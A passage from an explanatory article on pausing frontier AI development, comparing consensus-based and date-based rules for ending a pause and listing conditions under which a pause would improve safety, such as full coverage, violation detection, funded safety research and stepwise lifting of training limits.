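A rule for ending a pause would help only if its conditions could be met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. Scientists might take decades to agree, or might never agree. The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan with a date instead, which according to Axios' *First look* (2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over AI across more companies and countries.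 A date prevents an endless pause, but it could arrive before the safety research has succeeded.

### Conditions for a safer outcome

A pause has a positive expected effect on safety if the risk it would remove by working, multiplied by the chance that it works, exceeds the risk it would add by failing, multiplied by the chance that it fails. The following conditions make that more likely:

- The pause covers every developer near the frontier, including military programmes, or is short enough that those left out cannot take the lead.
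- The parties can detect a large violation in time to respond.
- Existing models are capable enough to teach researchers something about the danger, and AI cannot yet improve itself without people.
- Companies and governments pay for safety research and better security during the pause, and act on what they learn.
- Limits on training rise in steps when the pause ends, with tests after each step.
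- The rules state in advance what evidence would end or extend the pause, and who decides.
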